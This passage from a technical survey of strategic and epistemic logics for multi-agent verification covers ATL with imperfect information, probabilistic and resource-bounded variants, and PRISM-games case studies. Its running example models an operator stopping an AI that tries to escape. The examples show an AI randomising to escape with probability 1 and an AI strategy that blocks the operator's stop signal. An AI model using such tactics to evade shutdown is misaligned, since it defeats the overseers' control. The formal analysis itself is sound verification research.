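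These games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which can be found by working backwards from the last round. Rajasekaran and Vardi show that checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, while checking whether they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE. This is surprising because every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, and one might expect the stricter condition to be harder to check.

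In a game with a fixed number of rounds, strategies are subgame-perfect exactly if no agent can gain in any situation by changing one action and then returning to its plan. The checker can test each such change separately. These tests cannot settle whether strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because an agent's plan may be poor in situations that the strategies never reach, and a deviating agent need not return to it. The checker has to find each agent's best alternative over the whole game, and the calculation for each round depends on the result for the next.

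Exponential time is a serious limitation here because the input gives the number of rounds as an ordinary numeral, so a short description can specify a game with millions of rounds. If the game has no last round, we cannot work backwards from it. Rajasekaran and Vardi note that whether every such game has a Nash equilibrium is an open question, since an earlier claim of a two-agent counterexample was flawed.

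## Guarantees by agents that do not see everything

In every game so far, each agent can see the current state. Real operators usually see only part of it, such as the readings on a panel, and may not know which of their actions will work. Frank, the prisoner who mixed up his passwords, has this problem. One view, dating back to early AI research, is that agents have an ability only if they know how to use it.

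*Logics for Strategic Reasoning in AI* (Belardinelli, 2019) cites a 1969 paper in which McCarthy and Hayes distinguish three senses in which a computer program can achieve a goal. In the weakest sense, some subprogram would achieve the goal if it were in memory and running, even if nothing in the program refers to that subprogram. In a stronger sense, the program could also prove from the information in its memory that the subprogram would work. In the strongest sense, the program's usual problem-solving would find the subprogram.

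Moore's 1981 definition also requires knowledge. An agent can achieve φ if there is a particular action that it knows will either bring φ about or put the agent in a position to achieve φ. The second case covers finding things out first, so you can phone someone whose number you don't know if you know where to look it up.

### The running game with stop codes

Suppose the operator now has to enter a code to stop the system. The code is 1 or 2, so there are two running states, running-1 and running-2. This is what happens in running-1:

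| In state *running-1* | AI works | AI leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator waits** | running-1 | escaped |
| **Operator enters 1** | stopped | stopped |
| **Operator enters 2** | running-1 | escaped |

Running-2 is the same with the codes swapped. The operator's panel looks identical in both states. (Belardinelli describes a similar puzzle by Schobbens about a robber at a vault, whose guard sets the code to 0 or 1 every morning.)

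Under the standard definition, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped is true in both running states, since entering 1 prevents escape in one and entering 2 prevents it in the other. But an operator who doesn't know the code can only guess, and a wrong guess gives the AI time to escape.

### Local states and knowledge

To define knowledge, many researchers use *interpreted systems*, a framework by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. Each agent has a *local state*, which contains all the information it has at a given moment. The environment's state contains everything else, such as messages in transit. A *global state* consists of the environment's state and every agent's local state, and a *run* gives the global state at each moment. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) defines a protocol as a rule that gives an agent's permitted actions in each local state, so agents cannot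 act on information they don't have. An interpreted system is a set of runs, together with the basic facts true at each moment of each run.

An agent a knows φ, written K_a φ, if φ is true at every moment, in every run, at which a has the same local state as now. In running-1, the operator knows that the system is running but doesn't know that the code is 1, because she would have the same local state if the code were 2.

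This definition depends only on an agent's information and ignores the computation needed to reason from it. Under it, anyone who has seen a public encryption key "knows" the matching secret key, because only one secret key fits. The definition therefore overstates what agents know when security depends on a calculation being too long to carry out.

Some strategic logics also have operators for what groups know. Suppose the stop code is now 47, a day operator has seen only the 4, and a night operator has seen only the 7.

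| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| K_a φ | Agent a knows φ | The day operator knows that the first digit is 4 |
| E_A φ | Everybody in A knows φ | Both operators know that the system is running |
| D_A φ | φ follows from what the members of A know between them (*distributed knowledge*) | The operators have distributed knowledge that the code is 47 |
| C_A φ | Everybody in A knows φ, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end (*common knowledge*) | A supervisor tells both operators, in the same room, that the code has two digits |

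Common knowledge is hard to achieve by sending messages. Suppose the operators must turn two keys at the same time, and the day operator sends a message suggesting noon. The message may get lost, so she doesn't know whether her colleague has it. If he confirms, he doesn't know whether she got the confirmation. Each message that arrives adds one more level of "she knows that he knows", and no finite number of messages adds every level. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that practical systems cannot attain common knowledge, and define weaker versions that often suffice.

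Acting at the same moment requires common knowledge. If two operators always turn their keys together, an operator who turns hers knows that her colleague is turning his, that he knows she is turning hers, and so on. Common knowledge is easier to attain in *synchronous* systems, where every agent always knows the time. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) mostly assumes such systems. It also defines common knowledge for groups whose membership changes over time, such as "the processes that have not failed". *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) uses interpreted systems to check and construct protocols by which several processes agree on a value.

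Specifications can combine knowledge with the temporal operators. If K_b m means that b knows the content of message m, then

F K_b m ∧ G ¬K_c m

means that b eventually learns the message and the eavesdropper c never does. Tools such as MCMAS check formulas with knowledge operators, and the secrecy of a ballot is a requirement of the same kind. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, put ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ in front of this formula to say that a can make sure of both parts. Their goal for an exchange of encryption keys is that a and b can together reach a point after which each can always send the other any message in this way.

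### Having a strategy and knowing which one it is

To combine knowledge with strategies, we extend a concurrent game structure by specifying which states each agent cannot tell apart. An agent must have the same available actions in states it cannot tell apart, since otherwise it could distinguish them by their actions.

A *uniform strategy* prescribes the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. In the code game, a memoryless operator has three actions in each of two running states, which makes nine strategies. Only three of them are uniform: always wait, always enter 1 and always enter 2. None of these prevents escape from both states.

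Bulling and colleagues list four things that "the operator can prevent escape" might mean:

1. **A plan exists.** Some plan prevents escape, but the operator may not have the information to carry it out.
2. **Objective ability.** Some uniform strategy prevents escape from the actual state.
3. **Knowing that there is a strategy.** The operator knows that she has objective ability, but perhaps not which strategy works.
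4. **Subjective ability.** There is a uniform strategy that the operator *knows* will prevent escape.

Four versions of the code game separate them.

| Situation | A plan exists | Objective ability | Knows there is a strategy | Subjective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has set the code yet, and the operator will not see it | yes | no | no | no |
| The code is 1, but for all the operator knows, the panel is broken and no code works | yes | yes | no | no |
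| The code is 1, but for all the operator knows, it is 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The code is 1, and the panel displays it | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, the plan "enter 1 if the code is 1, and 2 if it is 2" would work, but it isn't uniform. In the third row, the operator knows that one of "always enter 1" and "always enter 2" will work, but she has no single strategy that works in both of the states she considers possible. The difference is again one of order, between "she knows that there is a strategy that works" and "there is a strategy that she knows to work".

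Adding a knowledge operator to ordinary ATL, as in K_operator ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped, is not enough to express subjective ability, as Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010) explain in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*. The formula is true when a winning strategy exists in every state that looks the same to the operator, even if the strategy differs from state to state, so it is true in the third row.

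Conversely, once ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ stands for subjective ability, we no longer need a separate knowledge operator, because K_a φ is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ U φ, as Bulling and colleagues note. The goal "φ until φ" is met exactly when φ is true now, whatever a does. The formula therefore holds if and only if φ is true in every state that looks the same to a as the current one.

#### Which kind of ability to ask about

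Objective ability is a weak condition for a person because it counts strategies the person could find only by luck, such as Frank entering the right password. Bulling and colleagues consider subjective ability closest to the everyday meaning of ability, especially for humans, and objective ability relevant to machines and programs. This makes sense because a program does not have to find its own strategy. If an engineer who knows the code installs a controller that enters 1, the controller will stop the system without any information about why 1 is right.

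For a human operator who has to work out what to do, subjective ability is the condition to check. It is also the safer condition, since a strategy that works from every state she considers possible also works from the actual state.

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) notes that the two readings agree if the coalition can tell the current state apart from all others and the goal doesn't itself mention abilities. It also describes a construction that links the two readings, in which a dummy agent starts the game by choosing one of the states that look alike. A strategy that succeeds from this new starting state has to succeed from every one of those states. In the first row of the table, for example, the operator's lack of objective ability before anybody sets the code matches her lack of subjective ability afterwards.

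### Four settings for information and memory

Assumptions about an agent's information and its memory are independent, which gives four combinations. Schobbens named them in 2004, using *I* and *i* for perfect and imperfect information, and *R* and *r* for perfect recall and memoryless strategies.

With imperfect information and perfect recall, a strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action after histories that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent cannot tell two histories apart if they have the same length and look the same to it at every step, so an agent with perfect recall always knows how many rounds have passed.

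Suppose an installer sets the code in the morning, before the AI can act. The table shows whether the operator can, from the morning on, make sure that the AI never escapes.

| Setting | The panel never shows the code | The panel shows the code once, then hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, perfect recall (IR) | yes | yes |
| Perfect information, memoryless (Ir) | yes | yes |
| Imperfect information, perfect recall (iR) | no | yes |
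| Imperfect information, memoryless (ir) | no | no |

Memory makes no difference to a simple goal like this one when agents have perfect information, but it can when their information is imperfect. The third setting is the natural one for a person with a good memory, but it is also the one in which model checking is undecidable for coalitions of two or more agents.

#### Perfect recall that forgets

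The standard definition of perfect recall has a strange consequence for formulas about abilities at later times. In the morning, an operator with perfect recall can make sure that the AI never escapes. Once the panel has hidden the code, she no longer can under this definition, because it evaluates her ability from the current state alone, as if she had just arrived. According to the formulas, the installer can therefore take away her ability just by starting the system, although she has forgotten nothing.

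Bulling and colleagues illustrate this with a shell game, in which a player sees which shell hides the ball but, under the standard semantics, loses the ability to find it when the shells close. They propose a semantics in which the truth of a formula depends on the whole history, so that players keep what they have learned. It gives the same answers as the standard semantics if agents have perfect information or if the formulas express objective ability, but different answers for subjective ability. The code game shows why the two agree on objective ability: "enter 1" works from running-1 whether or not the operator remembers that it does.

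The choice of semantics also affects which general laws hold. One intuitive law is that if an agent can keep p true forever, it still can in at least one possible next state. This law holds in the semantics of Bulling and colleagues but not in the standard one. For instance, under the standard semantics, the operator can keep the AI from ever escaping while the panel shows the code, but she cannot do so in the only possible next state.

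Even in the new semantics, agents remember the states they have observed but not their own actions. An operator who has entered a code may not know which one she entered. If this matters, the modeller can make the last action part of the state.

### What a coalition may share

A coalition's subjective ability also depends on whose knowledge counts. Bulling and colleagues use "everybody knows" as the default, so the coalition's plan must work from every state that at least one member considers possible. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Under common knowledge, the plan must work from even more states, including those that one member thinks another might consider possible. Under distributed knowledge, it must work only from the states that no member can rule out.

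In the earlier example, two operators each see one digit of a code. Suppose each also has a keypad for entering one digit. Each can enter the digit shown on their own screen without any communication, but whether each can enter the digit shown on the *other's* screen depends on what information they may share.

| What the operators share | Enter own digit | Enter other's digit, with the digits already on the screens | Enter other's digit, with the digits still to appear |
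|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ("everybody knows") | yes | no | no |
| What they know when they choose the plan | yes | yes | no |
| What they see throughout | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is the version of Dima and colleagues, in which each coalition has a supervisor that receives everything the members observe and tells each of them what to do. It tells them nothing else, so that they don't learn facts they could use later as members of a different coalition. Model checking for this version is decidable even with perfect recall. Bulling and colleagues object that it arguably treats the coalition as a single agent. The supervisor is a fair model of two operators with an open phone line, but not of robots that lose contact with each other.

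The default reading also breaks the law of coalition logic that a coalition never loses an ability by gaining members. Suppose the operator knows that the code is 1 and that the panel works, so she can prevent escape by herself. If a colleague who thinks the panel may be broken joins her, the two have no plan that works from every state that at least one of them considers possible, because no plan works if the panel is broken. Under the default reading, the coalition therefore cannot do what the operator can do alone.

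### Why the step-by-step algorithm no longer works

The ATL algorithm described earlier relies on a *fixed-point law*:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ ↔ (φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ)

With perfect information, A can bring about φ eventually exactly if φ is already true or A can force a next state from which it can bring about φ eventually. With imperfect information, this equivalence can fail in both directions.

**Objective ability.** Suppose nobody has set the code yet and the operator will never see it. Whichever code the installer chooses, in the next state the operator will have the objective ability to stop the system, by always entering 1 or always entering 2. So the right-hand side is true with "stopped" for φ. But the left-hand side is false, because she has no uniform strategy that works for both codes. An algorithm that worked backwards step by step would wrongly output that she can stop the system, because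 it would combine actions from two incompatible strategies. Belardinelli makes the same point with matching pennies.

**Subjective ability.** The forgetting described above causes a failure in the other direction. While the panel shows the code, an operator with perfect recall can stop the system eventually, but in the next state she no longer can under the standard semantics. The left-hand side is therefore true and the right-hand side false.

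Another obstacle, which Dima and colleagues point out, is that an agent may achieve a goal without knowing when. Suppose a stop signal takes between one and three rounds to arrive, and the operator's panel doesn't show whether the system has stopped. The system is sure to stop, but at different times in runs that look the same to the operator. She knows that it must have stopped only after three rounds. Their algorithm therefore has to track separately for each run whether the coalition has reached the goal.

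An agent must choose the same action in all states that look the same to it, so a strategy has to be judged as a whole. For memoryless strategies, Belardinelli concludes that no method does better than guessing a complete strategy and checking whether it succeeds. This makes model checking take more computation.

### Agents without a common clock

A concurrent game structure assumes that all agents act in step, as if they shared a clock, but many real systems have no such clock. *Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents* (Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk, 2020) gives the example of logistics robots in a factory, where the exact order of events in different places usually doesn't matter.

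Without a clock, agents also know less. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* models this by letting some agents perform a "null" action, which leaves their local state unchanged, so they don't notice that time has passed. An operator in such a system cannot follow the strategy "wait three rounds, then stop", because she cannot count the rounds.

Jamroga and colleagues model each agent as a separate small machine that moves from one local state to another through *events*. Events private to different agents can happen in any order, while a shared event happens only if all the agents involved take part. In their main example, the chair of a steering committee decides whether a conference should go ahead during an epidemic, and two other chairs then decide jointly whether to hold it on site or online.

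They found that adding strategies to this standard model, as they had done in earlier work, gave some wrong answers.

- **Deadlocks can count as success.** Suppose one chair accepts only an on-site conference and the other only an online one. Neither shared event can happen, so everything may come to a halt. The earlier definition considered only infinite runs. If a strategy allows none, then it is trivially true that all its infinite runs reach the goal, whatever the goal is.
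- **Receivers can block senders.** When one agent decides and another merely receives the decision, the model treats them alike. If an AI's strategy has to pick a single event, it can pick "receive the signal to continue", and then the operator's stop signal cannot happen. The AI has a veto that nobody meant to give it.
- **Fairness assumptions go wrong.** These assumptions are supposed to rule out runs in which an agent never gets a turn, but the earlier definition did not handle them correctly once agents had strategies.

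Jamroga and colleagues fix the first problem by adding "silent" steps in which nothing happens, so that a stuck system still has an infinite run on which to check the goal. They fix the second by letting an agent's choice cover several events at once, so that a receiver can be ready for whatever the sender decides. For the third, they define new fairness conditions for agents that initiate events and agents that react to them. They also prove that these changes still allow *partial-order reduction*, which shrinks the model by leaving out alternative orderings of independent events. Without it, many asynchronous systems would be too large to check.

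## Guarantees that count chance and cost

In the logics described so far, an agent either can ensure a goal or cannot. By this standard, an operator whose stop button fails once in a million presses is as unable to prevent an escape as one with no button. A strategy that burns a year's fuel also counts the same as one that burns none. Several logics make finer distinctions by attaching a number to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, such as a probability, a budget, a long-run average or a limit on the strategy's complexity.

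### Games with chance

In a concurrent game structure, the players' joint choice determines the next state, whereas in a *stochastic game* it determines only the probability of each possible next state. Suppose the operator's stop signal gets through with probability 0.9 and otherwise has no effect.

| In state *running* | AI works | AI leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator waits** | running | escaped |
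| **Operator stops** | stopped (0.9) or running (0.1) | stopped (0.9) or escaped (0.1) |

Chen and Lu proposed probabilistic ATL (PATL) for such games in 2007. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥q[ψ] means that A has a strategy that makes ψ true with probability at least q, whatever the other agents do. A strategy here assigns a probability to each available action.

In the new game, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩P≥0.9[G ¬escaped] is true. An operator who always stops prevents escape with probability 0.9 if the AI leaves in the first round, and with a higher probability if it works first, because the signal then has more than one chance to take effect. No strategy guarantees more than 0.9, since an AI that leaves at once escapes with probability at least 0.1 whatever the operator does. In ordinary ATL, which ignores the probabilities, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped is false.

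A guarantee with probability 1 is weaker than a guarantee on every run. If the AI always works and the operator keeps sending the signal, the system stops with probability 1, although there is a run on which every signal fails.

The logic rPATL adds *rewards*, which are numbers that add up along a run. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩R≤x[F φ] means that A can keep the expected total accumulated until φ comes true at or below x. If every round counts 1, an operator who always stops keeps the expected length of the game to at most 10/9 rounds. But she cannot limit the expected time until the system is *stopped*, because the AI can make one run in ten end in escape, and a run that never reaches the target counts as infinitely long. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extended rPATL from turn-based games to games with simultaneous moves.

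### Why agents need to randomise

In the two-gate game, an AI that picks gates at random eventually escapes with probability 1, so ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩P≥1[F escaped] is true although ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F escaped is false.

Without randomness, in ATL, neither agent could ensure its goal in this game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that, for the goals in rPATL, a coalition's highest probability of bringing about a goal and the others' highest probability of preventing it always add up to 1. Here they are 1 for the AI and 0 for the operator. In turn-based stochastic games, agents can do equally well without randomising.

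The "highest probability" may be a limit that no strategy reaches. Suppose the operator can send only one stop signal, which works only if the AI is leaving in that round. An AI that leaves with probability 1/100 in each round escapes with probability at least 0.99, because the signal has at most a 1 in 100 chance of catching it. A smaller chance of leaving raises that bound, but an AI that never leaves cannot escape. The AI can therefore guarantee every probability below 1, but not 1 itself. The algorithm of Kwiatkowska and colleagues compares the limit with the threshold, so it would count ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩P≥1[F escaped] as true.

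Randomising can also help agents who lack information or memory. In the game with a stop code, an operator who cannot see the code prevents escape with probability at least 1/2 if she picks 1 or 2 at random in each round. The memoryless robot in the corridor with two doors visits both rooms with probability 1 if it tosses a coin.

Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistic Strategic Timed CTL*, tested the second kind of case. A controller without memory decides which of several trains may enter a tunnel, and two particular trains must both get through by a deadline with probability at least 0.8. A fixed choice always favours the same train, so the controller has to choose at random. With a deadline of 100 time units, the check took 0.1 seconds for two trains and 493 seconds for four. With five, the computer ran out of memory. (A controller that remembered which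 train it had already let through would not need randomness at all.)

### Value iteration

PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games, finds these probabilities by *value iteration*. To find out how likely the AI can make an escape, it works out the highest probability the AI can guarantee within n rounds, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For n = 0, the value is 1 in *escaped* and 0 elsewhere. Each further pass has two steps for every state:

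1. For each joint action, calculate the average value of the next state, using the values from the previous pass.
2. Treat the resulting table as a one-round game in which the AI wants a high number and the operator a low one. Find the AI's best random mix of actions by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

In the two-gate game, the cells where the gates match contain the previous value v, and the others contain 1. The best strategy is to choose each gate with probability 1/2, which gives a value of (1 + v)/2. The values are 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it.

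For the unreliable stop signal, the first pass gives this table for *running*:

| | AI works | AI leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator waits** | 0 | 1 |
| **Operator stops** | 0 | 0.1 |

The AI leaves, the operator stops, and the value is 0.1. The second pass also gives 0.1, so the calculation has converged. The operator's guarantee is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

If the goal has a deadline, the method is exact. Otherwise PRISM-games stops when two successive passes nearly agree, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that stopping this way does not limit the error. Suppose a system escapes with probability one in a million per round, shuts down with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Its probability of eventually escaping is 1/2, but a calculation that stops once the value changes by less than one part in a million between passes would give about 1/3. For simpler models, researchers have solved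 this problem by calculating lower and upper bounds together.

### Equilibria with chance

Version 3.0 of PRISM-games also computes equilibria. It divides the agents into two coalitions with a goal each, and

⟨⟨A : B⟩⟩max≥x(P[φ] + P[ψ])

means that A and B have a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the probability of A's goal φ and that of B's goal ψ add up to at least x. The tool looks for the equilibrium with the highest sum. For goals without a deadline, whether an exact equilibrium always exists is an open question, so the definition lets agents gain a tiny amount ε by deviating. In all the experiments of this kind that Kwiatkowska and colleagues ran, ε turned out to be 0. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends the method to more than two coalitions, and later work covers agents that perceive their surroundings through neural networks.

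In one example, two users share a radio channel, and each has enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit at once, each succeeds only with probability q. If each wants its message to get through, the best equilibria are those in which one user waits until the other has finished, and both succeed with probability 1. There are two such equilibria, and, as in the examples of mechanism design, the calculation does not ensure that the users reach one of them.

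Probabilistic Strategy Logic, which Aminof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues introduced in 2019, can compare the probabilities that named strategies produce. Write p(x, y) for the probability of escape when the operator follows x and the AI follows y. In a game where the AI wants to escape and the operator wants to prevent it, a Nash equilibrium exists if

∃x ∃y ∀z (p(x, y) ≤ p(z, y) ∧ p(x, y) ≥ p(x, z)).

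The game with two gates has no equilibrium without randomness, but this formula is true there because neither agent can gain by changing strategy once the AI picks gates at random. Model checking for the full logic is undecidable if agents have perfect recall and decidable if they are memoryless.

### Robots and investors

In one PRISM-games case study, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each heads for the other's starting corner. With probability 0.25, a robot moves in a direction adjacent to the one it chose. The table shows the probability that the first robot reaches its corner without a crash.

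| Grid | Guaranteed whatever the other robot does | In the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.912 | 1 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.939 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.958 | 1 |

The guarantee is lower because it allows for a second robot that gives up its own goal to cause a crash. In the equilibrium, the robots have unlimited time to keep out of each other's way. With a tight time limit, the best equilibrium on grids with an odd number of rows can be unequal, with one robot taking the diagonal while the other goes round and is more likely to run out of time. The 24 × 24 grid has 330,626 states and 23 million transitions. With a limit of 24 steps, calculating the guarantee took about 4 minutes and finding the equilibrium about 29 minutes.

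A second case study concerns two investors and a market. Each month the investors decide whether to invest, and the market decides whom to bar, although it cannot bar anyone in the first month or two months running. Investors who cash in their shares in the same month make less profit. Over three months, the first investor can guarantee the following expected profit:

- **If the investors decide one after the other**, the best strategy is to invest in the first month, which guarantees 3.75.
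- **If everybody decides at the same time**, the best strategy is to invest in the first month with probability 0.49 and otherwise, usually, in the second. This guarantees 4.33, because the rival can no longer be sure of investing in the same month.

The turn-based model therefore understates what the investor can guarantee. Earlier versions of PRISM-games could handle only turn-based models. With a single investor, the order of moves makes no difference, because the market already knows when it is best for the investor to invest. The model for 48 months has almost 2 million states, and the calculation took 53 minutes.

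The largest model in the study had 3.3 million states, but the players had a real choice in few of them. When players have choices in almost every state, PRISM-games could handle hundreds of thousands of states for guarantees and tens of thousands for equilibria within two hours. Equilibria take longer because the tool lists all the equilibria of each one-round game to find the best. In a separate test, one such game with 12 actions per player had 523,251 equilibria, and the solver needed almost two hours for it.

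### A rocket with only the weather against it

Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, applied PATL to Perun, a research rocket from the Polish company SpaceForest. At each time step, the rocket keeps its engine on or turns it off. They estimated the probability of each transition by counting how often it occurred in test flights and simulations. They also built a model without probabilities and another in which the rocket reads only rounded sensor values.

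The main question was whether the rocket can finish its flight close to the planned trajectory with a probability of at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.9. The table gives the highest of these probabilities that the rocket can guarantee.

| Time step | States | No probabilities | Probabilities | Probabilities and rounded sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1,102 | true | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 s | 2,209 | true | 0.25 | 0.25 |
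| 0.2 s | 5,602 | true | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | true | over 4 hours | over 4 hours |

The "true" in the third column probably means only that a good flight is possible if the weather cooperates. If the weather counted as an opponent in that model, a strategy that succeeded there would succeed with probability 1 once the probabilities were added, and the rocket would pass the test at 0.9, which it fails.

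The answers also depend on the time step. Another property requires the rocket to be close to its planned trajectory whenever its engine is off. With probabilities and full information, the answer for a probability threshold of 0.5 was true with a time step of 1 second, false with 0.5 seconds, true with 0.2 seconds and false with 0.1 seconds. The rocket's real abilities do not change with the time step, so an answer this close to the threshold depends on how the modeller divides up the data.

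The rocket has no opponent, so with full information this is the easiest kind of stochastic game, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time. The time-out at 11,210 states in the fourth column is therefore due more to the model checker than to the difficulty of the problem.

### Budgets

Resource-bounded ATL, by Alechina, Logan and colleagues, gives every action a cost. The formula ⟨⟨Aᵇ⟩⟩ψ means that coalition A has a strategy that ensures ψ at a total cost to A of at most b, whatever the others do. The others' costs do not count toward b, and every agent can always do nothing at zero cost.

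In the running game with a reliable stop signal, suppose the operator has a third action, *block*. Blocking costs one unit and keeps the system running for another round whatever the AI does. Waiting and stopping cost nothing.

With a budget of b, the operator can keep the system running for b rounds and then stop it. But ⟨⟨operatorᵇ⟩⟩G running is false for every finite b, because after at most b blocks she has to stop the system or wait, and if she waits, the AI may leave. Ordinary ATL ignores the cost of blocking, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G running is true in this game.

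If actions can only use up resources, the ATL algorithm still works on an enlarged game whose states also include the remaining budget. A whole-number budget of b increases the running example from 3 states to 3(b + 1).

Some actions may also produce resources. Suppose that after every block the system goes into maintenance for one round, during which the AI cannot leave and the operator can earn one unit. A budget of 1 then lasts forever, because she earns back each unit she spends. But if she could earn more than she spends, the amount left could grow without limit, and the enlarged game would have infinitely many states.

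Alechina, Logan, Nguyen and Raimondi proved in 2014 that model checking for resource-bounded ATL remains decidable when actions can produce resources, although it needs at least exponential memory. A coalition with more resources can still do everything it could do with fewer. If a run returns to an earlier state with at least as much of every resource as before, the coalition can therefore repeat the loop forever. Every infinite run contains such a return, so the algorithm never has to follow a run indefinitely.

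Small changes to the logic make the problem undecidable. In 2010, Bulling and Farwer studied a range of logics for agents with resources and found that model checking was undecidable in most settings where total resources had no bound. The difficulty arises when a formula can express that a stock is empty, which is possible if an inner formula inherits what is left of a budget and states that the agent has too little for some action. A machine can run any computer program if it has two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero, so a model checker for such a logic would have to decide whether arbitrary programs halt. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues later found that decidability can also depend on whether agents can always do nothing without using resources.

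### Long-run averages

For a system meant to run forever, the cost per round is often more useful than the total. No finite budget is enough to block forever, but an income of one unit per round is. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds such rates to ATL*. Each state has one or more numbers, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ carries a condition on their long-run averages. A single strategy must ensure both the temporal goal and this condition, whatever the others do.

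This is stronger than ensuring each separately. Suppose blocking is free, and each round is worth 1 in *running* and 0 elsewhere. The operator can ensure F stopped by stopping the system, and can ensure an average of 1 by always blocking. No strategy does both, because every round after stopping is worth 0.

Najib's main example has two robots that carry pallets from two loading bays. In each attempt, both robots must choose the same bay, and other traffic may block the aisle. A delivery is worth 4 to the production line that the bay serves. If an attempt fails, both lines lose 1 and the system enters a recovery state, after which the aisle is clear for the next attempt. The robots must serve both lines infinitely often and keep each line's average at or above q.

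Suppose the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can. If the robots always agree and alternate between the bays, they repeat a six-step cycle in which each line gains 4 and loses 2, for an average of 2/6 = 1/3. The robots cannot guarantee both lines an average above 1/3. Every delivery comes after a blockage, so it adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the two lines' total and takes at least three steps, which means the two averages add up to at most 2/3. The robots need to remember only which bay they served last.

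Some averages can only be achieved with unlimited memory. Suppose an operator must test the stop signal infinitely often, and a round is worth 0 if she tests and 1 otherwise. If she tests once every n rounds, her average is 1 − 1/n and she has to count to n. To reach an average of exactly 1, she has to test more and more rarely, for example in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and no finite memory can track the growing gaps. Najib proves that finite memory is enough for any threshold strictly below the best average achievable with perfect recall.

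With one average per formula, model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*. The same holds for several averages if agents have finite memory, but the question is open for perfect recall. Averages do not replace budgets, because they are unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. An operator who spends a million units in the first hour and nothing afterwards has an average cost of 0.

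### Strategies simple enough to follow

A strategy may use no resources and still be too complicated for a person to carry out. Natural ATL (NatATL), by Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, therefore limits the complexity of strategies. A memoryless natural strategy is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that" (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026, *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*). The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last rule applies in all remaining cases. The strategy's complexity is the total size of its conditions, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k ψ means that coalition A can ensure ψ with strategies whose complexities add up to at most k.

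"Always stop" is a single rule with complexity 1. If the stop code may be any number from 1 to 20 and the operator's panel displays it, she needs a different action for each code, and so 20 rules. She can then prevent escape with k = 20 but not with k = 19, although in ordinary ATL the number of codes would make no difference. Limiting complexity suits voters and other people who have to remember instructions, but it suits software less well because a program can follow a long list of rules as easily as a short one.

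Natural strategies with memory replace the conditions with patterns in the history, such as "the system has been running for three rounds". For memoryless strategies and a fixed k, model checking takes polynomial time, but the known method goes through the possible lists one by one. With five basic facts, three logical connectives, three actions and k = 3, the standard bound on the number of lists is about 8⁹ × 3³, or 3.6 billion.

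Aruta and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to propose strategies and a model checker to test them. On their new set of 4,211 problems, the combination gave the right result 92% of the time. It also handled cases with 11 agents in the coalition and k = 100, which are far too large to solve by listing every strategy. If the model checker accepts a proposal, the coalition certainly has the ability. A failed search doesn't prove that the coalition lacks the ability, because the language model may have missed a simple strategy that works.

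## Hostile or rational opponents

An ATL guarantee must hold whatever the other agents do, while rational verification checks what holds when they pursue their own goals. These standards can lead an operator to opposite choices. In the running game, she should stop the system at once under the first standard, but under the second she can leave it running if she knows that the AI wants this too.

### The argument for assuming the worst

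Brice illustrates worst-case reasoning with a hydroelectric dam. When the water is high, the controller can release some or hold it back. If it holds the water back, a drought or a request for electricity may lower the level in time, but rain will cause a flood. A controller that must never allow a flood therefore has to release water whenever the level is high. Treating the weather as a hostile opponent is only a way of allowing for everything it might do.

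The best argument for this approach is that it needs no theory of the opponent. If the operator stops the system at once, the AI does not escape, whether it wants to escape, wants to work, misjudges the operator or has no consistent goals. AI agents could not defeat the guarantee by colluding, because ATL treats everyone outside the coalition as a single adversary. The guarantee depends on the model listing all the agents' possible actions, but so does every other result about the model.

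### The car in the garage

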